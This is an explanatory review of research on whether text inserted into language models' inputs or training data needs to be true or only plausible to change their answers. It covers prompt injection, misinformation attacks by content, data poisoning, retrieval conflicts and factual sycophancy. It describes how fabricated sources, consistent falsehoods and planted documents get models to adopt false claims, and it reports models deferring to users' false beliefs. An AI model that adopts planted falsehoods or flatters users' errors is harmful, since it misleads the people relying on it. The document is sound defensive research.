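# Plausibility versus truth in adversarial content aimed at language models

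## What it means for inserted text to be plausible or true

People use language models, which are computer programs that take in text and produce more text, to answer questions, summarise web pages and do tasks such as booking travel. Much of the text these programs take in comes from strangers. Inserted content is text that an outside party places in a model's input or training data to change what the model says or does. Some of it is true, some is false, and some, such as a bare order or a meaningless string, is neither. The question is whether inserted content has to be true to work or only has to look likely.

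### Prediction and truth

Developers first train a model on a very large collection of documents, from which it learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. To a document $x$ made up of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the model assigns the probability

$$\hat p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \hat p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Training adjusts the model to make its average log loss small. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write that loss as

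$$L(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right],$$

where $p$ is the distribution from which the training documents come. A document to which the model gave a low probability adds a lot to the loss, and the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the collection. Neither formula has a term for truth. Suppose that seven in ten of the documents that answer some question give the same false answer, in contexts that are otherwise alike. The model with the lowest loss then gives that false answer a probability of 0.7. A true statement gets a high probability only to the extent that people write it often.

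Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, coined the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that have a high likelihood on the training distribution. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 model) replied only that you smash a mirror, while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model they tested was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a human participant, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. These figures are now dated, and the test is harsher than a random sample of misconceptions would be, because more than half of the questions survived a filter that removed those GPT-3 consistently got right. Kalai and colleagues note that later stages of training reduce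 common misconceptions, but those stages start from a model that has already learned to imitate.

Models also make errors that don't come from misconceptions. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model with well-calibrated probabilities must produce some plausible falsehoods about arbitrary facts, which it can't work out from patterns in the data. They found no such statistical pressure for facts that appear repeatedly or follow a rule, like sums. The later paper by Kalai and colleagues gives an example. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining. A model's knowledge is therefore uneven, and it would probably resist inserted text less on obscure subjects than on familiar ones.

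### Why prediction may still favour truth

A serious counterargument is that true statements about a subject agree with one another because they describe the same facts, while errors vary. A model trained to predict text could therefore improve its predictions by distinguishing true text from false, even though nobody labelled either.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that accurate sources share features such as formality and agreement with certain facts, so a model can learn them as a cluster. They fine-tuned the Alpaca model on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on unrelated questions from the same benchmark. The share of its answers that human judges rated truthful rose from 32 to 58 percent. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 7 percent. The team acknowledges that some of the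 gain may come from surface patterns, since "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. In a companion experiment with invented arithmetic, small models learned to separate true equations from false ones only when some of the simulated sources were reliable throughout. They largely failed when each source was right about different things.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, put a number on the incentive. In their toy setting a document holds two statements, which are both true with probability $\rho$ and otherwise both random. A model that works out from the opening statement which kind of document it has in front of it saves, on the next one, up to

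$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits of loss. The saving is a full bit when half the documents are true and only about 0.08 bits when 99 percent are, yet their small networks learned the distinction even at 99 percent. For evidence that real text has this structure they turned to news articles, where two events labelled as certainly false turned up together about twice as often as chance would predict. Those labels mark events that an article presents as not having happened, which is a rough stand-in for false statements.

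This kind of sensitivity to truth is a weak defence, however. A model that has learned that false statements tend to appear together will assign a higher probability to further falsehoods after a few have appeared. When Ravfogel and colleagues placed two false sentences before a question for Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the probability of the correct answer was 4.55 times lower than after true sentences.

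Whether a model favors correct statements over errors depends partly on how consistent the errors are. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. It then measured the correct solution's share of the probability relative to every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that only copies frequencies would score 50 percent. In a model of 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59.0 percent against random errors, but 48.8 percent against errors that all followed one consistent false rule, or 49.3 percent among solutions of equal length. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The correct solution was favored over one false rule of a different construction,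 so consistency alone does not determine the result, and Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models. Someone planting text on purpose can tell the same false story every time, unlike careless writers, whose errors are scattered.

### Three senses of plausibility

Truth here means literal truth about the real world, regardless of what a tradition or belief system holds, which is how Lin and colleagues used the word. A set of true statements can still leave a false impression. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) examines this problem, as does a later section. Plausibility means how acceptable a text looks to the model, and writers use the word for at least three properties.

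Textual likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to a string of words, whatever the string claims. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that LLaMA-2-70B rates France as the most likely country to follow the words "The city of Paris is not in", although the resulting statement is false. Truth and log probability correlated at 0.85 across plain statements about which country a city is in, but at −0.63 when "not" was added to the same statements. On a broader set of statements, the link is loose. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, tested true and false statements in eight languages. When one true and one false statement are drawn at random from their English set, the true one has the higher likelihood per token about 72 percent of the time. In Hindi the figure is 56 percent, where chance would give 50 percent.

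Fit with prior knowledge is how closely a claim agrees with the model's prior answer, which it gives from training alone with no document supplied. For the large GPT-3 model, a web page with the claim that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck fit well, and a page correcting the superstition fit poorly. Fit differs from textual likelihood because a sentence's probability also depends on word choice, length and frequency. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared sentences about probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or yesterday. In models with at least two billion parameters, directions in the model's internal activity separated these categories at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes far better. A model may therefore have information about what can happen that sentence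 probability does not reflect.

Apparent support is anything that seems to back a claim, such as sources, evidence or arguments. A rating on a hotel page has apparent support if it is attributed to a tourist board inspection, even if no inspection took place. Such support can make up for a claim's poor fit with prior knowledge, and it is often easy to fabricate.

### Two routes, and two kinds of content

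Inserted content reaches a model through its input or its training data. The input includes what a user types and what the system collects on the user's behalf. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), for example, the system fetches documents relevant to a question and adds them to the input before the model answers. These documents can mislead the model even when nobody intends harm. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, recall that in 2024 Google's AI Overviews took a joke from a forum and recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza. In data poisoning, someone places chosen text in the training data so that the trained model acquires a belief or behaviour. "Belief" here means only that a model behaves as if a claim were true.

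The role of plausibility depends on where the text is inserted. Text in the input competes with an answer the model already has, while text in the training data helps form that answer, in competition with the other training documents.

Inserted content can also be divided into commands and claims. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, illustrates the difference with two versions of a web page that sells airline tickets for £100. One version tells the reader to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. This is a prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input to make the model depart from what its user or operator asked for. It is indirect because it appears in a page the model reads, not in the user's message. The other version promises to refund 90 percent of the price after three days. If that promise is a lie, an agent that buys the ticket has fallen for what Schlichtkrull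 calls an attack by content, which manipulates with false, biased or misleading information and contains no injected command. In Schlichtkrull's tests, which a later section covers, unprotected models passed most such material on to users.

A command cannot be true or false, though the claims around it can. The refund promise is true only if the owner pays the refund, but the page has the same words either way. A model that reads only the page therefore cannot respond differently in the two cases, however good its judgement. Truth can affect the model's response only through other information it has access to, such as what it learned in training, other documents it has been given, or a search for outside evidence.

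### Four claims that need separate tests

"Inserted text need not be true, it only has to be plausible" sounds like a single thesis. It contains four:

1. Truth is not necessary: some false insertions work.
2. Truth gives no advantage: of two equally plausible insertions, one true and one false, the true one does not work better.
3. Plausibility is sufficient: an insertion that is plausible enough will work.
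4. Plausibility is necessary: an implausible insertion will fail.

Claims about the roles of truth and plausibility need very different amounts of evidence. One false page that reliably changes a model's answer is enough to show that inserted text need not be true to work, though truth may still help. Showing that truth gives no advantage requires comparing true and false versions across enough cases to detect a modest advantage. A single plausible text that a model consistently rejects refutes the strict claim that plausibility is sufficient. Researchers can still measure how often plausible text works by its adoption rate, the share of cases in which a model adopts the claim in the inserted text. If gibberish can also change what a model does, then plausibility is not necessary either.

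The meaning of a claim about plausibility also depends on which sense of the word is used. A text that fits poorly with prior knowledge may still succeed because it appears well supported. That would be evidence against the need for fit, but not against the need for support. If "plausibility" covers everything about a text that a model could detect, two equally plausible texts will have equal effects by definition. The claim that truth gives no advantage can therefore be tested only if experimenters measure plausibility separately from the outcome.

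### What a fair comparison requires

An experiment on the effect of truth needs a true and a false version of each insertion that match in wording, apparent source and prior strength, which is how strongly the model favours or disfavours the claim before it reads anything. Wording is the easiest of these to match. Marks and Tegmark filled fixed templates with, for example, a city and a country, so that true and false statements differed in only a word or two. But as the Paris example shows, statements that share a template can still differ in likelihood. They therefore added a control set of text that made no factual claim and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, to check whether an apparent signal of truth was only a signal of probability.

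Prior strength is harder to control for, because models have learned mostly true things about familiar subjects. A true insertion will usually agree with the model's prior answer and a false one will usually contradict it, so if false insertions do worse, the experimenter may have measured only that conflict. The prior can also interfere by limiting how much acceptance can rise. Zheng and colleagues had five models judge true and false statements about wind energy, with and without an unrelated passage about everyday activities in the input. The passages raised acceptance of the false statements by 14.22 percentage points more than they raised acceptance of the true ones. But the models already accepted about 89 percent of the true statements, so that figure could rise by 11 points at most, and the difference is weak evidence that falsehood itself makes a model suggestible.

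The same study shows why the comparison also needs a neutral insertion. In a shopping task with one correct choice, moving a review from the right product to a worse one shifted the models' choices by 16.89 points, while turning criticism into praise shifted preference for the reviewed product by only 2.19 points. Even bad reviews of the worse product made the models more likely to pick it. Most of the effect came from mentioning the product at all, but someone who compared a false review only with no review would have attributed it to the review's content.

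Scoring can also mislead, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. A model that spreads its probability over the wrong answers will seem to prefer the truth when the right answer is compared with only one of them. In Krestnikov's measurements, correct solutions held 59.0 percent of the probability against all possible random errors, but appeared to hold 77.6 percent against the one error that the training data contained.

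An experimenter can separate truth from prior strength by varying them independently. Besides the usual pairs, the experiment then includes true claims that contradict the model's prior answer, such as corrections of popular misconceptions, and false claims that agree with it. The experimenter can also choose subjects on which the model has no prior answer. Invented people and places are convenient for comparing more and less plausible falsehoods, since no model has read about them. But claims about them have no true version, so measuring the effect of truth requires real facts that are obscure or too recent for the training data.

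## When inserted text contradicts what the model already knows

Suppose a user asks a model for the maximum daily dose of a drug, and a web page in the model's input gives the wrong number. The model may have learned the right number in training. Its training and the page both affect the probability of each next token, and together they make one number more likely than the other. The model has no separate mechanism for resolving the conflict. To test which source prevails, researchers first record the model's answer without the document, then add the document and record whether the model follows it, repeats its earlier answer or says something else.

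### Early results

The first experiments seemed to contradict one another. Longpre and colleagues (2021) took passages that contained a correct answer and swapped in a wrong name. Across seven models, the models kept the answer they had learned in training about 47 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues (2023) generated fluent passages supporting a wrong answer, and models followed such a passage about 96 percent of the time when it was the only one in the input. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to coherence. If someone changes only the name in a passage, the rest still describes the original person, and a model can detect this mismatch, which is absent when the whole passage is written to support the false answer.

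Both kinds of passage were false, so truth can't explain the difference. Coherence may explain it, but the two teams also used different models, two years apart. Xie and colleagues also found that their result had a limit. When the input included another passage that agreed with the model's prior answer, models tended to follow that one. This may partly explain why *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) still describes models as often ignoring documents that conflict with their training.

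Du and colleagues (2024) gave each document a persuasion score, for how far it moves a model's answers, and each person or thing asked about a susceptibility score, for how far documents can move the answers about it. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, credit them with tracing the outcome of a conflict between a document and the model's knowledge to how familiar the model is with the subject. In Du and colleagues' controlled tests, assertive wording also made documents more persuasive, but Hagström and colleagues (2025) found almost no such link in real documents.

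Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?*, sorted questions by how certain a model said it was, then supplied either a correct document or a copy in which the word "Tom" replaced the correct answer. LLaMA2 and two of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models relied less on both versions as their stated certainty rose, but they relied heavily on documents overall, whether or not the answer in them was right. "Tom" can hardly have been a sensible answer to most of the questions, so a document could influence a model even when its false answer was implausible.

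### ClashEval

If an experiment uses only false documents, a model that ignores every document gets a perfect score. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) therefore also includes cases in which the document is right and the model's prior answer is wrong. Its 1,294 questions cover six domains: drug doses from a medical reference site, Olympic records, figures from March 2024 news stories, and years, personal names and places from Wikipedia. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote each question from a source page and picked out the correct answer and the excerpt that contained it.

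The team then altered the answer inside the excerpt to varying degrees. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by ten factors from 0.1 to 10. They shifted years in steps of 20, up to a century in either direction. For names and places, they asked for a slight, a significant and a comical change, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. In the standard prompt, they told the model to answer the question using the retrieved context, without warning that the context might be wrong.

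| Model | Adopted a wrong document over its own right answer | Adopted a right document over its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

False text can make a model answer wrongly even when it knows the right answer. The paper's widely quoted figure, that models override their own correct knowledge more than 60 percent of the time, is true only of the two GPT models. Anthropic's Claude Opus kept its correct answer in 58.5 percent of cases, adopted the inserted wrong answer in 31.3 percent and gave a third answer in 10.2 percent.

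Every model also adopted correct documents more often than wrong ones, by about 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and 59 for Opus. This gap may partly reflect how confident the models were in their original answers. The rate for correct documents comes from questions the model had got wrong without help, and a model may be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. For example, GPT-4o answered only 8.8 percent of the news questions correctly without a document, so they make up about a third of the questions it got wrong and under 4 percent of those it got right. It gave its news answers an average probability of 0.47, compared with 0.68 for all its answers, so a correct news excerpt often contradicted an answer in which GPT-4o had little confidence.

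The wrong documents also include tenfold errors and joke names like "Blob Lawnface", which are stranger than anything in the correct documents, since those are real. Such errors are easy to reject, which must explain part of the gap. ClashEval therefore doesn't show how much better a true document would do than an equally believable false one against an equally firm prior answer.

When the document is wrong and Opus's prior answer is right, Opus gives a wrong final answer 31.3 percent of the time, according to the paper's table. The paper's text defines "context bias" as this same probability but reports it as 15.7 percent, almost exactly half. The same halving holds for all six models, and each model's reported accuracy is the average of its success rates with wrong documents and with right ones. The published bias therefore appears to be a share of all cases, including the half in which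 the document was right, so the table's figure is the one to use.

### Distance and confidence

Wu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the data and found that adoption clearly fell as the altered value moved further from the correct one. At the same distance, Opus followed wrong documents 30 percent less than GPT-4o. They describe this as distance from the truth. When the model's prior answer is right, however, this is the same as the distance from that prior answer, and the model can compute only the distance from its prior answer.

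One worked example separates plausibility from truth. The question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for agitation. The reference answer is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. When given versions of a document with different doses, it accepted the correct 30 mg, but it also accepted 45 mg, which is wrong and further from its original answer than the correct dose is. It rejected 3 mg, 12 mg and 300 mg, answering 20 mg each time.

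The model's refusal of 12 mg is odd if only distance from the prior answer matters, because 12 is closer to 20 than 45 is. Perhaps the model had learned that ordinary doses exceed 12 mg, which would make 12 an unlikely maximum. A single example can't confirm this explanation, but it does show that fit with prior knowledge involves more than closeness to the answer the model would have given.

Another example, in which GPT-4o seems to accept an absurd value, is weak evidence that a tenfold error can succeed, because the row is almost certainly mislabelled. The question is about the Olympic record in the men's 10,000 metres speed skating. The reference answer is 49.45 seconds, and the model accepted a document that gave 8 minutes 10.45 seconds, about ten times as long. A skater who covered 10,000 metres in 49.45 seconds would be travelling at over 700 kilometres an hour. The speed at the supposedly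 absurd time is about 73 kilometres an hour, which is closer to what a person can do. The altered times are also multiples of 49.045, not 49.45, which suggests a copying error.

Models also preferred the document less often when they were more confident in their prior answer. For the models that expose token probabilities, Wu and colleagues compared the average probability of the prior answer with the rate at which the model preferred the document. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45 depending on the domain. At the steepest, a rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of the prior answer went with a fall of 4.5 points in preference for the document. *When to Trust Context* (2025) likewise found that six models followed altered documents more often on facts they did not know or were unsure of than on facts they knew well.

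The team also tested a defence based on the model's confidence. The model answered each question with and without the document. The team ranked each answer's probability against those of other answers produced the same way, then kept the answer with the higher rank. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 75.4 percent. The share of all cases in which a wrong document overrode the model's own answer fell from 30.4 to 10.7 percent, but the share in which the model rejected a correct document rose from 2.1 to 8.5 percent. Adding four more documents on similar subjects also reduced GPT-4o's adoption of wrong documents, from 58.2 to 38.3 percent, and of correct ones, from 90.3 to 86.8 percent.

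### A Bayesian illustration

Bayes' rule gives one account of why distance and confidence should both matter. Let $a$ be the model's prior answer, $v$ the value in the document, and $d$ the event that a document gives $v$. Then

$$\frac{P(v \mid d)}{P(a \mid d)} = \frac{P(v)}{P(a)} \times \frac{P(d \mid v)}{P(d \mid a)}.$$

The left side is the odds, after the model has read the document, that the document's value $v$ is right rather than the prior answer $a$. The first factor on the right is the same odds before reading, which reflects how well $v$ fits the model's prior knowledge. The second is how many times more often documents give $v$ when $v$ is true than when $a$ is true.

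The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to its own answer to the olanzapine question, 20 mg. Suppose also that a document gives the true dose 90 percent of the time and any particular wrong dose 2 percent of the time. The second factor is then 0.90 / 0.02 = 45.

| Dose in the document | Probability before reading | Odds against 20 mg before reading | Odds after reading | Choice |
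|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mg (true) | 0.15 | 0.25 | 11.25 | document |
| 45 mg (near but false) | 0.05 | 0.083 | 3.75 | document |
| 300 mg (absurd) | 0.0001 | 0.00017 | 0.0075 | 20 mg |

The model switches to any dose whose odds after reading exceed 1, which here means any dose it had given a probability above about 0.013. The true dose, 30 mg, does best only because training gave it a higher probability than the false dose, 45 mg. If those two probabilities had been swapped, the false dose would have done best.

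A more confident model resists both kinds of correction. If it gives 20 mg a probability of 0.95, 30 mg 0.02 and 45 mg 0.01, the odds after reading are about 0.95 for 30 mg and 0.47 for 45 mg, so it rejects both the truth and the near miss. The second factor depends on the source. If the documents were less reliable and the factor were 5, the model in the table would accept 30 mg, at odds of 1.25, and reject 45 mg, at 0.42. A named authority in the text would raise the factor if the model believed it.

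Deliberate planting undermines the assumption behind the 45. Someone who wants the model to say 45 mg will write 45 mg whatever the real dose is, so the two probabilities in the second factor are equal and the factor falls to 1. A reader who knew the text was planted would still answer 20 mg in all three rows. On this account, inserted text works because the model treats it like an ordinary document, whose author had some reason to get the dose right.

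Pham Van and Tran use the same rule to ask which source is right when the two conflict. If $C$ means that the document is right, $M$ that the model is right, and $E$ is whatever evidence the system has about them, then among conflicts

$$\log \frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(M \mid E)} = \log \frac{P(C)}{P(M)} + \log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid M)}.$$

The first term on the right depends on how often documents are right in the setting where people use the system, which a model can't determine from a single input. The second is zero for any evidence that looks the same whichever source is wrong. The size of the disagreement may be evidence of this kind. The team tested this by giving Llama-3.1-8B the same questions with right and with wrong knowledge-graph data and measuring how far the data moved its probabilities for the first word of the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shift was larger for wrong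 data by 0.069 on average. But among cases with wrong data, it was 0.375 when the model knew the answer and 0.367 when it did not, a difference within the margin of error. A model can therefore use disagreement to detect a conflict, but not to decide which source to believe. If it distrusted every surprising document, it would also reject true ones whenever its own answer was badly wrong.

### Newer models

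Most of the models in ClashEval are more than two years old. More recent experiments show the same main patterns but complicate the Bayesian account. Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence, such as a claim that the wrong person directed a film, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent. How well known the subject was made almost no difference for four of the five models tested. This is hard to reconcile with an effect of prior confidence, although rates this close to 100 percent leave little room for such an effect to show.

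In many of these cases, the models may have gone along with the false sentence without being persuaded by it. The prompt contained only that sentence and the question, so a model could have taken the sentence as a premise the user wanted it to accept. When the prompt asked the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence in 6 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model.

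In a third version, the model first answered the question on its own, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. The rates of following the false sentence fell to 85.1 percent for Claude and 84.0 percent for GPT-5.5, and familiarity with the subject now affected the rate in all five models. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence in 84.6 percent of cases on the most obscure subjects and 53.8 percent on the best known. A strict Bayesian reader would learn nothing from repeating its own answer, so the drop suggests that a model doesn't always use what it knows unless something in the conversation prompts it to. The change of wording may also have contributed to the drop.

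Researchers have no settled way to tell whether a model holds an answer firmly. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) picked out 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8 percent. In one case the model reliably named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, then switched to Jacob Palis after simulated colleagues agreed on Palis.

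The team got a better indication from related facts. For each answer, they wrote roughly eight related questions, then multiplied the model's success rate on the main question by the geometric mean of its success rates on the related ones. They compared the top and bottom 35 percent on this score, using only questions the model had answered perfectly on its own. Under pressure from simulated colleagues, Qwen3 lost 17.6 points of accuracy on the top group and 28.8 on the bottom one. A model may therefore be more resistant to a false claim when it knows related facts as well as the fact itself.

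Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models. They kept only questions that all five answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time without a document. They created new false documents by having a model expand the most believable wrong option from multiple-choice questions in health, economics and psychology. They also reused passages from Xie and colleagues. In both sets, the models followed the false document in most cases, so Xie's finding about fluent counter-evidence still holds for current models. The exception was a third set, FaithEval, whose passages openly contradict common sense. About a third of all responses mentioned the conflict, and those that did were much more likely to keep the right answer.

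In a second experiment, the models used the false documents in practical tasks, such as updating a hospital protocol. Luo and colleagues also had each model rate the documents in isolation, from 0 for scientifically impossible to 3 for in agreement with established knowledge. As the average rating rose, the share of responses that flagged the conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter. Separate ratings for expert style and internal coherence were close to the maximum for nearly every document, so they can't explain the fall. This is good evidence that fit with existing knowledge matters, though the models supplied the ratings themselves, and not flagging a false claim isn't quite the same as adopting it. The models flagged true documents far less often, but those documents also agreed with the models' existing knowledge.

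A test can separate truth from such agreement only if the model lacks the relevant knowledge. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) comes close to this with 3,629 questions about news events. For each question, a model wrote a true passage and a false passage of similar length, both in the style of a news report. The standard prompt warned the tested model that the passage might be wrong and asked for the answer it believed correct. On events from before their training ended, models resisted the false passages best when they could answer without help. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer on 33.1 percent of the questions it knew and 76.4 percent of those it did not, and DeepSeek-V3 did so on 63.2 and 91.6 percent.

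The instructions around a passage changed these rates a great deal. When the prompt asked GPT-5.1 to check whether the passage was trustworthy but also to use it as the main basis for the answer, adoption on questions whose answers it knew rose to about 70 percent. When the prompt warned of deliberately misleading text and gave the model's own knowledge priority, adoption fell to 12.9 percent. The passages and questions were identical, so no measure of a text's plausibility can predict its adoption rate without taking the prompt into account.

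On events from after their training, the six models answered at most 10 percent of questions correctly without a passage, and true passages had no visible advantage over false ones. GPT-5.1 gave the false answer 92.0 percent of the time after a false passage and the right answer 86.9 percent of the time after a true one. On earlier events, these figures were 42.7 and 92.3 percent. Among the other models, only o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, followed true passages more often than false ones, by 5.7 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed both 71.6 percent of the time, and the remaining three followed false ones more often. These results do not establish that false passages work better, because Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and judged the answers, with no human check, and a planted answer may be easier to recognise in a reply than a real one.

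## How named sources and fabricated evidence raise belief in a false claim

A model wrote all the passages in FutureBench, true and false, in the style of a news report, so they had the same kind of apparent support. To find out how support affects belief, an experimenter has to keep the claim the same and change its source or evidence.

In an early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein collected real web pages that gave opposite answers to contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and checked which pages the models' answers matched. A page's relevance to the question had a large effect, while scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to value, had little. Because contested questions have no agreed answer, the experiment couldn't test whether true pages were more convincing than false ones.

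In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with questions that do have a right answer. They had a model write passages supporting either a wrong answer or the right one in eight styles, including rumour, clickbait and conspiracy theory. Relevant false passages lowered the accuracy of three open models by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant or empty passages usually lowered it by 6 points at most. No style changed the odds of an error by more than about a third compared with a plain false statement. True passages raised accuracy, but they could only help on questions that a model would otherwise get wrong, so comparing the gain with the loss doesn't show which kind of passage was more convincing.

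### Who makes the claim

An explicit statement about the source has a much larger effect than style. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They took questions that a model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. The sentence credited the answer to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a textbook or several independent sources. In another version, the model called a lookup tool, which returned the wrong option.

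The same false answer changed the models' responses whichever source it came from. Experts, textbooks and tools had far more influence than the user, and an acquaintance had slightly less influence than the user. Most models adopted the false answer nearly as often when the user said a tool had returned it as when the tool itself returned it. Most of the tool's influence therefore came from the idea that someone had looked the answer up, which anyone can claim in a sentence.

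In a separate test, the added sentence gave the source's record, which was 20, 50 or 90 percent correct. Models followed the wrong answer more often as the figure rose. Bayes' rule also gives more weight to a better source, through the same factor that was 45 in the olanzapine example. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options. If a source's errors are spread evenly over nine wrong options, the factor for the weakest source is

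$$\frac{0.2}{0.8/9} = 2.25,$$

and for the other two it is 9 and 81. But honest mistakes tend to be plausible ones. If half of a source's errors fall on the option it has named, the three factors are only 0.5, 2 and 18, and the weakest source should make the model more confident in its own answer.

Shapira and colleagues chose plausible wrong options. They had another model, Llama-3.3-70B, score the options for each question and used the wrong one with the highest score. The false claims therefore already fit prior knowledge to some extent, and they tested no implausible claims for comparison. ClashEval instead varied the false value and kept the source the same. Neither experiment shows whether a textbook's endorsement could get a current model to accept an absurd answer.

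Researchers call a model's deference to a user's false beliefs factual sycophancy, and often attribute it to training models to win people's approval. Shapira and colleagues argue that models defer mostly because they give weak evidence too much weight. They told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's false suggestion had about the same effect in both cases. When the user and a professor backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with the professor.

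Some of the team's results with two small open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, fit this account less well. Qwen changed 51.3 percent of its correct answers when the user expressed a belief or a doubt, and 73.6 percent when the user only wanted a certain answer to be right. A wish isn't evidence, so something other than weighing evidence must have contributed. Llama changed about the same share in both cases, 57.4 and 57.7 percent.

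The same models also abandoned correct answers more often when the user gave a reason with no content. In one condition, the user disagreed with the model's answer and asked it to reconsider. In another, the user added a stock justification that was the same for every question, for example that the wording of the question ruled out the other choices. The justification raised the rate at which Qwen abandoned correct answers from 38.1 to 72.1 percent, and Llama's rate from 84.7 to 89.7 percent. Instructing Llama to check the user's claims before agreeing lowered its rate to 25.1 percent when the user gave no reason, but only to 79.2 percent when the user gave one.

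### True assertions and false ones

All of the claims in the main experiment were false. To see whether models that resist false claims also resist corrections, Shapira and colleagues added questions that a model had first answered wrongly, each paired with the right answer. These questions made up half of the set.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
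| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

These rates combine true and false assertions. If the two count equally, Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least about 96 percent of the false claims from credible sources, even if it accepted every true one. Its acceptance rate could therefore have been at most about 4 points higher for true claims than for false ones. The rate for Opus 5 is consistent with a wider range of results. It may have accepted none of the false claims and 54 percent of the true ones, or about a quarter of each. It therefore rejected at least 46 percent of the true corrections. Some of those rejections may have been justified, because the questions that a strong model gets "wrong" probably include some with errors in the answer key.

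Opus 5 might resist every source because it is more confident in its answers. The team therefore compared each model with and without system prompts that told it not to agree too readily with the user. These prompts didn't mention experts, textbooks or tools, but they made the models less responsive to those sources too. Across the four models, the drop in responsiveness to the user and the drop in responsiveness to the other sources had a correlation of 0.87.

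A second experiment looked for the cause inside Llama and Qwen. The team collected 512 cases for each model in which it gave in to a user, then estimated how much each of its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, contributed to those responses. If $\ell$ is the model's loss on a response and $w$ is a weight, then setting $w$ to zero changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta \ell \approx -w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}.$$

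A large positive value means the response becomes less likely without that weight. The team protected weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, then set to zero the 1,000 highest-scoring weights among the billions remaining. The share of cases in which Llama gave in to the user fell from 57.4 to 37.5 percent, and Qwen's fell from 51.3 to 29.4 percent. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. General abilities such as reading comprehension and programming stayed close to their original level.

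The paper's appendix reports results for true and false claims separately for these two models. The figures below are shifts in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the answer that the user or source asserted. A shift of 6.14 multiplies the odds by about 460.

| Model and speaker | True claim, original model | True claim, weights removed | False claim, original model | False claim, weights removed |
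|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, user | 5.91 | 2.95 | 5.59 | 3.63 |
| Llama, reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 6.49 | 3.88 |
| Qwen, user | 19.06 | 13.29 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
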